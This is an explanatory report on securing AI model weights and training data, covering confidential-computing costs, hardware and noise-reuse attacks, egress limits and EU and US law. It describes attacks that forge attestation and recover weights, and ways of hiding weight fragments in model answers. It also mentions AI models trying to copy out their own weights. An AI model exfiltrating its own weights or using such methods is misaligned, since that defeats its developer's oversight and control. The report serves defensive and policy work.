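| Asad and Grunseid: one GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
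| Asad and Grunseid: training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang: answering questions | 13–27% |

The difference comes mostly from software. Confidential mode hardly slows the calculation itself, but it makes every message between the main processor and the GPU more expensive. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer. In a simplified test, producing the next token took 181 separate commands, so the extra time was

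181 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

This accounted for more than half of the total slowdown, which increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the GPU recorded all the commands once and replayed them as a bundle, each step took 2.59 milliseconds with protection and 2.50 without.

Yin and Wang found a similar bottleneck in moving data. One program could send 55 gigabytes a second to the GPU normally but only 11 in confidential mode. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one that opened several protected channels at once. In one kind of test, changing one scheduling setting recovered 57% of the lost speed. They also found that the penalty grows as GPUs improve. The same software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300, which calculates much faster but has a protected link that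 is no faster.

A company that needs 1,000 GPUs without protection would have to buy about 31 more to make up for a 3% loss, and about 540 more for a 35% loss. Many companies would forgo protection rather than buy 540 more GPUs. In practice, then, adoption depends mainly on whether a developer has engineers who can adapt the software.

These results call for some caution because Yin and Wang ran most of their headline tests only once, and Asad and Grunseid tested only one server and left out the time for attestation and start-up. That server's eight GPUs together have about 1.46 terabytes of memory, so the example model's 2-terabyte file would not fit without compression. Spreading a model over several servers would add network traffic to protect, which neither team measured. Both teams work for companies in the confidential-computing business, and neither tested whether the protection holds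 against an attacker.

Results were similar for NVIDIA's earlier Hopper generation. According to Yin and Wang, studies of the H100 found that GPU calculations ran within a few percent of normal speed. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly steady loss of throughput. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the loss on the newer H200 shrinks when the GPU handles more requests at once or longer inputs, as others had found on the H100.

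### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 researchers published three attacks on confidential computing: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker fits a small device between a server's memory module and its socket. SecurityWeek puts the cost of the Battering RAM device at $50. WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, and SecurityWeek reports that it affects the latest confidential-computing products from both Intel and AMD.

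*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a shared cause. Under a given key, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address to the same result, so someone watching the memory can learn from repetitions. An earlier Intel technology for consumer chips varied the result at every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. A fix would require new hardware, which *TEE Anchor* considers unrealistic to wait for.

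In TEE.fail's most serious result, the researchers extracted a signing key and used it to forge attestation evidence. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview on a research forum, reports that they produced an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements that still passed at the highest level of trust. They could also defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because it depends on the processor's virtual machine.

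An attacker may therefore not need physical access to the developer's servers. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor that reports the right measurement, an attacker could compromise a processor they own and use that processor's key to sign a false report. They would still need the encrypted weights and a way to reach the service, but they would not have to get past the guards at the developer's data centre.

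The best available answer is to accept attestations only from known machines. Intel says a machine's owner can show control of it with a certificate presented during attestation. *TEE Anchor* proposes a system, covering different makers' products, in which the organisation operating the hardware endorses it. An attacker would then need access to one of the known machines. But this brings back some of the trust that confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer who rents servers no longer has to trust the cloud company's software but still has to trust the people who can open the racks, and one who puts the model on a customer's premises has to trust the customer.

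Intel, AMD and Arm told the Battering RAM researchers that their products are not meant to defend against physical attacks, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change its position, and AMD said it had no plans for a mitigation. Intel also recommended physical security and said that a memory-encryption feature on some of its processors can give additional protection against Battering RAM.

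The researchers accept that the attacks need physical access, but say that no software or firmware update can fix the flaw behind Battering RAM and that memory encryption needs a fundamental redesign. For TEE.fail, they recommend software countermeasures, which they expect to be expensive. The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence of TEE.fail being used in a real attack when it was published in October 2025. The manufacturers have been open about excluding physical attacks from their protections, but the exclusion is awkward because customers buy confidential computing largely to protect themselves from whoever runs the machine, and that operator usually has physical access to it.

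Some weaknesses can be exploited without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method of extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so anyone with it can make an out-of-date chip appear fully updated. A developer can refuse to release decryption keys to that generation of processor. Yin and Wang found a gap in newer machines on which several customers can share the network connecting the GPUs. A customer can check the processor and the GPUs, but not yet the software that controls this network or the routes it has set up.

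### Why protecting only part of a model can fail

Some designs for phones and other machines without a confidential GPU keep only a small part of the work in protected hardware and send the heavy multiplications to an ordinary GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) showed that a common shortcut makes these designs insecure.

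Suppose the protected part has a list of numbers, a, and needs to multiply it by a table of disguised weights, W. It adds random noise m to hide a, and the GPU returns

(a + m) × W = a × W + m × W.

The protected part then subtracts m × W to get the answer. But calculating m × W for fresh noise takes as much work as the multiplication it wanted to hand over. To save time, designers calculate the result in advance for a small, fixed set of noise lists, m₁ to m_K, and mix them in new proportions for each request:

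m = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + α_K m_K

The noise is always a mixture of the same K lists of numbers, and only the proportions change. If each list has thousands of numbers and K is 10, the noise can vary in only ten independent ways. Reusing the lists is much the same mistake as reusing a nonce, because an attacker who controls the rest of the machine can observe many requests, work out what the mixtures have in common and separate the noise from the data.

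Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes, and showed that the method also works on models with 405 billion parameters. A related attack defeated the checks that two other systems use to detect a GPU returning false results. Both attacks work even if the protected hardware is perfect, so better chips would not solve the problem. Using fresh noise would solve it, but would lose most of the time saved. Putting the whole model inside the protected area is safer where suitable hardware is available.

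### Limits on outgoing traffic

A developer can also assume that an intruder will eventually reach the plain weights, and make it slow to take them away. The example model's 2 terabytes are 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries a gigabit (a billion bits) a second, sending them takes

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours.

| Limit on outgoing traffic | 2-terabyte original | 223-gigabyte compressed version |
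|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 30 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 2.1 days |

With the lower limit, stealing the compressed copy would take about as long as Hugging Face took to notice its intruders. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that a thief can compress a model more heavily than an ordinary user would, which makes the theft quicker and harder to detect. So a developer should base the limit on the smallest version still worth stealing, not on the size of the stored file.

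Anthropic described its limits on outbound network traffic in a 2025 report on ASL-3, the security and deployment standard it had newly adopted for its Claude Opus 4 model. It called the limits preliminary and more experimental than the rest of its new controls. It aimed to lower them until even a thief who had broken deep into its systems could hardly remove the weights before someone noticed. Introducing the limits had already forced the company to find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic also said its systems could block suspicious traffic when they detected unusual bandwidth use. The report gave no figures for the limits, and the standard did not aim to stop states that target the company specifically or insiders who can access systems that process the weights. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

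The limit can be very low if the server only has to send out text. Suppose one replica writes 10,000 tokens a second across all its customers. At four bytes a token, that is 40 kilobytes a second, and the 2-terabyte file would take 579 days to send at that rate. But if 1,000 replicas send their answers through a single exit with one combined limit, an intruder who can use all of it needs only about 14 hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies the attacker's main advantage as the huge number of requests that users expect to make. Each replica should therefore have its own limit, so that an intruder who takes over one cannot use the allowance of the others.

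*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests tightening the limits by compressing the answers, since text shrinks far more than weights do. If a program could compress the text to an eighth of its size before it left, the 579 days would become almost 13 years. For the most capable models, the paper proposes that a weaker model write the full answer and ask the stronger one questions that take only a few bits to answer. That limit is severe and would probably suit only some kinds of work.

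An intruder who controls a replica might also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking whether the answers leaving a server are ones the model would have produced. The method assumes that the attacker has no other way to get the weights out, such as through a developer's laptop or the data centre's back door.

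Limits on outgoing traffic protect large models by making them slow to send, but they do little for small ones. At 10 megabits a second, a thief could send out the hospital's 20-megabyte adapter in 16 seconds. No practical limit would stop a thief from sending out the 32-byte data key. The limits also cause trouble for the developer, who sometimes has a good reason to move a whole model to another data centre. Those transfers need a separate, closely supervised route, which an attacker will try to use.

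### Scrambled memory, incomplete files and sealed hardware

Researchers have proposed several alternatives or additions to confidential computing. Jain and colleagues' CloakLM scrambles the arrangement of the weights in a GPU's memory. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, remove an essential part of the weights from the file on a device. Gekker and colleagues want to build a sealed module that stores the weights and does all the calculations with them.

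| Measure | What it would stop | Main gap | Speed lost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Reading by the host's software or other customers | Physical attacks; flaws in the approved program | About 1–3% if well adapted | On sale |
| CloakLM | Easy use of raw copies of GPU memory | An attacker who controls the serving machine's system software | Very little | Research software |
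| LoREnc | Direct use of a model file copied from a device | Theft of the restoration keys; possibly fine-tuning | Under 1% | Research prototype |
| Secure weight module | Nearly all direct theft of weights, even by states | Copying the model through its answers | Target of under 10% | Design only |

CloakLM defends against an attacker who can copy a GPU's memory, or the data travelling to it, from outside the serving software. The software normally stores weights in long, orderly blocks, which makes such a copy easy to interpret. CloakLM scatters and shuffles the weights, and the serving program keeps a record of where they are. It also restricts traffic on the link to the GPU, so that an attacker has less spare capacity to use. In tests by Jain and colleagues, Llama and Qwen models ran at nearly normal speed with CloakLM. CloakLM needs no special hardware, which is useful for a company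 with a mix of older machines.

The weights are still unencrypted, however, and an attacker who gets the map or takes over the operating system can put them back in order. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". How much work this adds for an attacker is uncertain, because the pieces of a shredded model may fit together in recognisable ways, and capable AI agents are making such patient work easier.

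LoREnc starts from the fact that a few strong patterns account for much of what a table of weights does. It splits each table into two parts,

W = W̃ + L

where L contains the strongest patterns and W̃ is what remains. The device stores only W̃. An authorised user also gets an adapter that supplies the missing part for a particular task, in a form that works only with restoration keys kept in protected hardware. With the keys, the model's output is the same as before. Without them, an image generator produced meaningless pictures, and GPT-2 repeated the same word and quotation mark over and over. On a smartphone, the extra calculation added 0.22% to the time for the part of the model that Ahn and colleagues could fit in memory.

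They do not claim that recovering the original is mathematically impossible, and their own test of fine-tuning gives some reason for concern. On a measure of how well pictures match their descriptions, the original image generator scored 0.267 and the protected version 0.118. After one round of fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, the protected version scored 0.231. Ahn and colleagues describe this as far below the original, but the attacker had regained

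(0.231 − 0.118) ÷ (0.267 − 0.118) ≈ 76%

of the lost score. Another method did worse, with a complete recovery after only 1,000 examples. So LoREnc may deter someone who wants to run a copied file straight away, but it is not a substitute for ordinary encryption, and it still depends on protected hardware for the keys.

The secure weight module is the most ambitious proposal. Existing confidential computing relies on dozens of components, any of which might have a flaw that exposes the weights. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. It would accept a question, run the model and return an answer, and its circuits would have no command for reading out the weights. The weights would sit in their own section of memory, which could send data to the calculating circuits only along fixed paths. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything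 else. Gekker and colleagues hope that a device this simple would be easier to verify mathematically than an ordinary GPU.

A hardware security module already protects keys in a similar way, but the chip inside it is fairly simple. The new module would have to contain something as powerful as a GPU, seal it against attackers with a state's resources, and still let engineers update its firmware. Specialist firms estimate that the sealing alone would take 18 months to four years to develop, and Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production. They also say it may never work with all existing AI systems, which they consider acceptable because it is intended only for the most sensitive models.

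## What do laws require, and what do AI developers do?

European and British law requires organisations to limit the personal data they train on. The rules on encrypting weights are looser. The most detailed ones are in a voluntary EU code, while California requires large developers to publish and follow security practices they choose.

| Instrument | Force | Status in December 2026 | Main effect on data or weights |
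|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Binding | In force since 2018 (the UK has its own version) | Minimise personal data and keep it secure |
| EU AI Act | Binding | The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Summarise training content; secure the most capable models |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Published July 2025 | Encrypt unreleased weights |
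| California's SB 53 | Binding | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan for securing weights |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish cybersecurity practices |
| Company frameworks | Promises | Companies revise them often | Varies by company |

### What data protection law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a data minimisation rule in Article 5(1)(c) that also applies in Britain. It limits personal data to what is necessary "in relation to the purposes for which they are processed", so a dataset can be lawful for one purpose and excessive for another. A hospital might need full patient notes to train a model that summarises them, but not to train one that predicts how many beds it will need.

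The ICO accepts that AI generally needs a lot of data and says that data minimisation does not mean "process no personal data". It warns that data scientists may collect as much as possible by default, and tells organisations to consider minimisation from the design phase. An organisation that buys an AI system should do the same before it signs the contract. A developer that provides a model to clients remains responsible for assessing whether the clients' use of it could expose the training data.

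Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost, and gives encryption and pseudonymisation as examples. A company can therefore lawfully leave some personal data unencrypted, but it would struggle to defend that choice for patient notes, since encrypting files is cheap and common.

The GDPR also gives organisations a reason to encrypt personal data. An organisation normally has to notify the people affected by a breach if it is likely to put them at high risk. Article 34 removes that duty if whoever obtains the data cannot read it, for instance because it is encrypted. A hospital that loses an encrypted drive but not the key may therefore not have to notify its patients. Encryption would not exempt the hospital if an attacker opened the same files with a stolen password.

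Breaking the minimisation rule can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits for breaking the security duty are €10 million and 2%. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fines would be €80 million and €40 million.

### When do the weights count as personal data?

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that regulators cannot treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and must judge each case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

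If a model is not anonymous, storing it counts as processing personal data, and Article 32 of the GDPR requires the developer to secure the weights. If it is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the weight file, although it still applies to any training data the developer has kept.

In a July 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection regulator had argued, by contrast, that a large language model stores no personal data, because its weights record relationships between fragments of words and not facts about identifiable people. On this view, the law applies to the training data and the model's answers, but not to the stored model. The Board's test fits the evidence better, since researchers have recovered names, phone numbers and whole books from weights. But the test is hard to apply, because a model that withstands today's extraction attacks may not withstand better ones.

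It is safest for a hospital that fine-tuned a model on 10,000 patient notes to assume that the weights are personal data. The Board lists evidence that could support treating them as anonymous, including steps to limit the personal data collected and the results of tests against extraction and membership inference. Minimisation is a legal duty in itself, and it can also help a developer show that its model is anonymous.

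### Can training on the web satisfy the minimisation rule?

Critics of web-scale training argue that a developer that copies billions of pages cannot explain why it needs any particular person's details. They also object that when the purpose is to build a model that can do almost anything, almost any data could help, so a limit to "necessary" data excludes little. Most of the people whose data is copied have no relationship with the developer and may not know that it has their data.

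Developers reply that a general-purpose model needs a large volume of data to work, and that no one can reliably remove every personal detail from a collection that large. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted much of this argument when it refused a consumer organisation's request to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court found that training needed large amounts of data which Meta could not reliably and completely anonymise, and that no less intrusive method would work as well. The ruling came in urgent proceedings about one company's plans, so it does not settle the question for the whole web.

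Much of the disagreement is about whether the test applies to the dataset as a whole or to the details in it. A developer can make a good case that a language model needs trillions of words, but a much weaker one for keeping millions of private phone numbers, which do little to teach a model grammar or chemistry. The ICO approach supports applying the test to both. Web-scale training can probably satisfy the rule if the developer removes the identifiers and sources it can find, but a large purpose does not excuse failing to remove them.

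### Two cases that ended in orders to delete

The United States has no general federal law equivalent to the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has instead used laws against deceiving customers and a law on children's privacy.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them, and had misled users about face recognition, a feature it developed partly with their photos. Under a settlement that became final in May 2021, Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete the retained photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

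In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle government allegations that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default and had not fully honoured parents' requests to delete them. Amazon had argued that the recordings helped improve Alexa's speech recognition. The settlement required it to delete certain recordings and barred it from improving its products with data covered by deletion requests.

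Both companies settled, so no appeal court tested the FTC's reasoning. The Everalbum order is still a warning that keeping records in case they prove useful puts the model at legal risk as well as the records. A developer can lose its whole investment in training a model by keeping old photos that it could have deleted at almost no cost.

### What the EU code requires for stored weights

The EU AI Act requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb multiplies parameters by training tokens by six, so for the example model, with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

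6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25,

which is nine times the threshold. The hospital's small fine-tuned model would fall far below it.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains one way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to comply with the law. Appendix 4.2 sets objectives for protecting unreleased weights and lists a measure for each. Appendix 4.3 covers the software through which people and programs access the weights.

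| What needs protection | Measure in the code |
|---|---|
| Stored weights and weights in transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with keys on a Trusted Platform Module |
| Temporary copies | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into non-persistent memory |
| Weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate", with attested hardware |
| The full set of copies | A secure internal registry of every device and location that holds them |
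| Copying | Access controls, with alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Access through software | Multifactor login, checks on authorised users at least every six months, limits on output |

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security chip, usually built into one computer. Non-persistent memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Under the code, a server can therefore decrypt the example model into working memory, but it can't save an unencrypted 2-terabyte copy on its own disk to speed up the next restart.

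The encryption clause is less strict than it first looks. It calls for weights to always be encrypted in transit and storage, but only "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for reducing the risk, so inconvenience alone is a weak reason not to encrypt. But the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, also lets companies replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, a developer could keep its master key in a central hardware security module instead of a TPM, as long as it justified the change to the EU's AI Office.

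Companies also have to specify which attackers they plan to stop. At a minimum, these include outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. That is close to RAND's OC3 class, so the code's minimum is roughly SL3. Companies must consider state attackers only if they expect them. The code also covers insiders, including disgruntled staff, industrial spies, and AI models that try to copy out their own weights.

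AI makes the €1 million budget harder to interpret. It typically cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to take over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, which nobody was defending. At that rate, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts. Real targets are harder, but a company that judges the threat only by what ten people could do by hand will probably underestimate it.

### When the code stops applying, and when companies must report theft

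The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. It also ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The first exception makes sense if the danger is that a thief will misuse the model's abilities, because the thief could download the more capable model instead. But the release of a stronger public model does not protect phone numbers memorised by an older private one, so developers still need to secure those weights under data protection law.

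Companies must send the AI Office a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include theft of its weights. The code defines exfiltration of weights as unauthorised "access or transfer", so an intruder who opened the file without copying it could also trigger the duty to report. Companies must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

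Fireworks AI discovered its first breach in October 2026 and took 34 days to announce that the breach had affected customers' incomplete models. The five-day rule would probably not have applied, because it covers developers of the most capable models and Fireworks mainly hosts models for other companies. Contracts with hosting companies therefore need their own deadlines for reporting theft.

### Who signed, and what has happened since enforcement began

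The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in August 2026, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the encryption terms. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list.

A company that doesn't sign the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) must still obey the Act if it offers its models in the EU, but it has to show compliance in another way. Signing mainly reduces paperwork and uncertainty. In July 2026 OpenAI published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

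The duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed separate rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It did not delay enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models.

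On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, did not name the companies but said the main aim was to learn how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

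By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their security in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament, who object that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

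The code gives some grounds for that objection. It requires independent security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate, and then "as appropriate" to the risk. Companies must give the AI Office any review reports they have, subject to confidentiality, but the published summary can leave out details that would help an attacker. Leaving them out is reasonable, but the public then has to rely on the regulator's judgement, which often depends on trusting the company.

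The stray checkpoint that OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in shows why verification matters. The company had signed a code that calls for a registry of every place where weights are stored, but even if it kept one, the registry could have missed that copy. An outside reviewer might find such an omission by searching the storage systems, but not by reading a policy.

### California and New York

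California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier" developers, those that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The example model, at 9 × 10^25, would fall just below the threshold, but later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so its developer could do little further training before crossing it.

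Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The law doesn't require any particular security measure, so a company could comply without encrypting anything if it published an honest plan that relied on other protections, although such a plan would be hard to defend in public.

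According to the California Legislature's summary, large developers must write, implement and publish the framework, so the law can make a company's promise enforceable. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers may remove details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. So a reader may learn that a company encrypts its weights but not who can use the keys.

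SB 53 counts theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, whereas the EU code treats the loss of the weights as serious in itself. The EU's approach is more useful for security, because a regulator that learns of a theft only after someone is hurt has lost its best chance to warn other developers.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the act closer to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Like SB 53, the act requires large developers to publish their cybersecurity practices, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. SB 53 generally allows 15 days.

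The larger difference may be who makes the detailed rules. New York gives broad powers to its Department of Financial Services, which has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for almost a decade. The department could use those powers to set more specific requirements for model weights, but large developers have no duties under the Act before January.

### What the companies promise

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). These frameworks describe the protections each company plans to add as its models become more capable. The table compares the 2025 frameworks of five American developers and includes DeepSeek, which had not published a comparable one.

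| Developer | Attackers or level of protection named | What it has said about encrypting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, corporate spies, most insiders and untargeted state attacks | Lists encryption among its expected controls |
| OpenAI | Stronger security for models with "High" capability; no single class of attacker | Proposed in 2024 that weights stay encrypted until they reach the GPU |
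| Google DeepMind | RAND's SL2 for several dangerous abilities, rising to SL4 for automated AI research | Follows from the RAND levels it recommends |
| Meta | Protection against hacking and theft for high-risk models; no class of attacker | No specific terms |
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | No specific terms |
| DeepSeek | None | Publishes the weights of its main models |

Anthropic gave the fullest account of its security target. It described more than 100 security controls when it introduced its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights, and named the attackers it did not expect to stop. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale, which makes its promises easier to compare, but recommending a level does not show that the company has reached it.

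The EU code reduces these differences. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but not Meta, signed the chapter that calls for 256-bit encryption or an equivalent, so those four have accepted more specific terms than some of their own frameworks contain.

Companies disclose less about training data. They usually name broad sources, such as public web pages, licensed collections, users' conversations and synthetic text, without listing the contents. Meta said it trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek gave a figure of 14.8 trillion for its V3 model. Readers cannot tell from these totals how many personal records the companies removed. The AI Act now requires a public summary of training content, but Euractiv reported in August 2026 that many developers had supplied only brief information or none. That week, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, including some that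 had not published the summary, about compliance with copyright rules.

### How secure are the weights in practice?

Public estimates of the security levels that developers have reached are informed guesses. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, placed its fictional leading company at SL2 in early 2026, with SL3 still in progress and protection against states far off. Companies' stated targets suggest a similar level, since most aim to stop criminals but do not promise to stop a determined state. A company may have done better since, but none of the frameworks in the table reports a test in which outsiders tried to steal the weights.

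General security certificates do not fill this gap, because an auditor can check the encryption settings without testing whether an engineer could take a checkpoint home. A summary of an independent attack exercise would be the most informative evidence, stating the class of attacker, their starting access and the result. A company could publish this summary without revealing its defences.

### How many ordinary organisations use the controls?

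No widely cited survey seems to measure how many organisations minimise their training sets or encrypt their model files. The closest figures cover data security in general. In a 2024 survey of nearly 3,000 IT and security professionals, Thales, a technology company that sells encryption products, found that fewer than 10% of organisations encrypted at least 80% of their sensitive cloud data. Respondents may not have counted the encryption that cloud companies apply by default, so the low figure may reflect how much data customers encrypt themselves more than how much is encrypted at all.

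IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches covered 600 organisations that had been breached. About 13%, or 78 organisations, reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those said they had lacked proper access controls for AI. Because the sample includes only breached organisations, it can't show how common weak controls are elsewhere.
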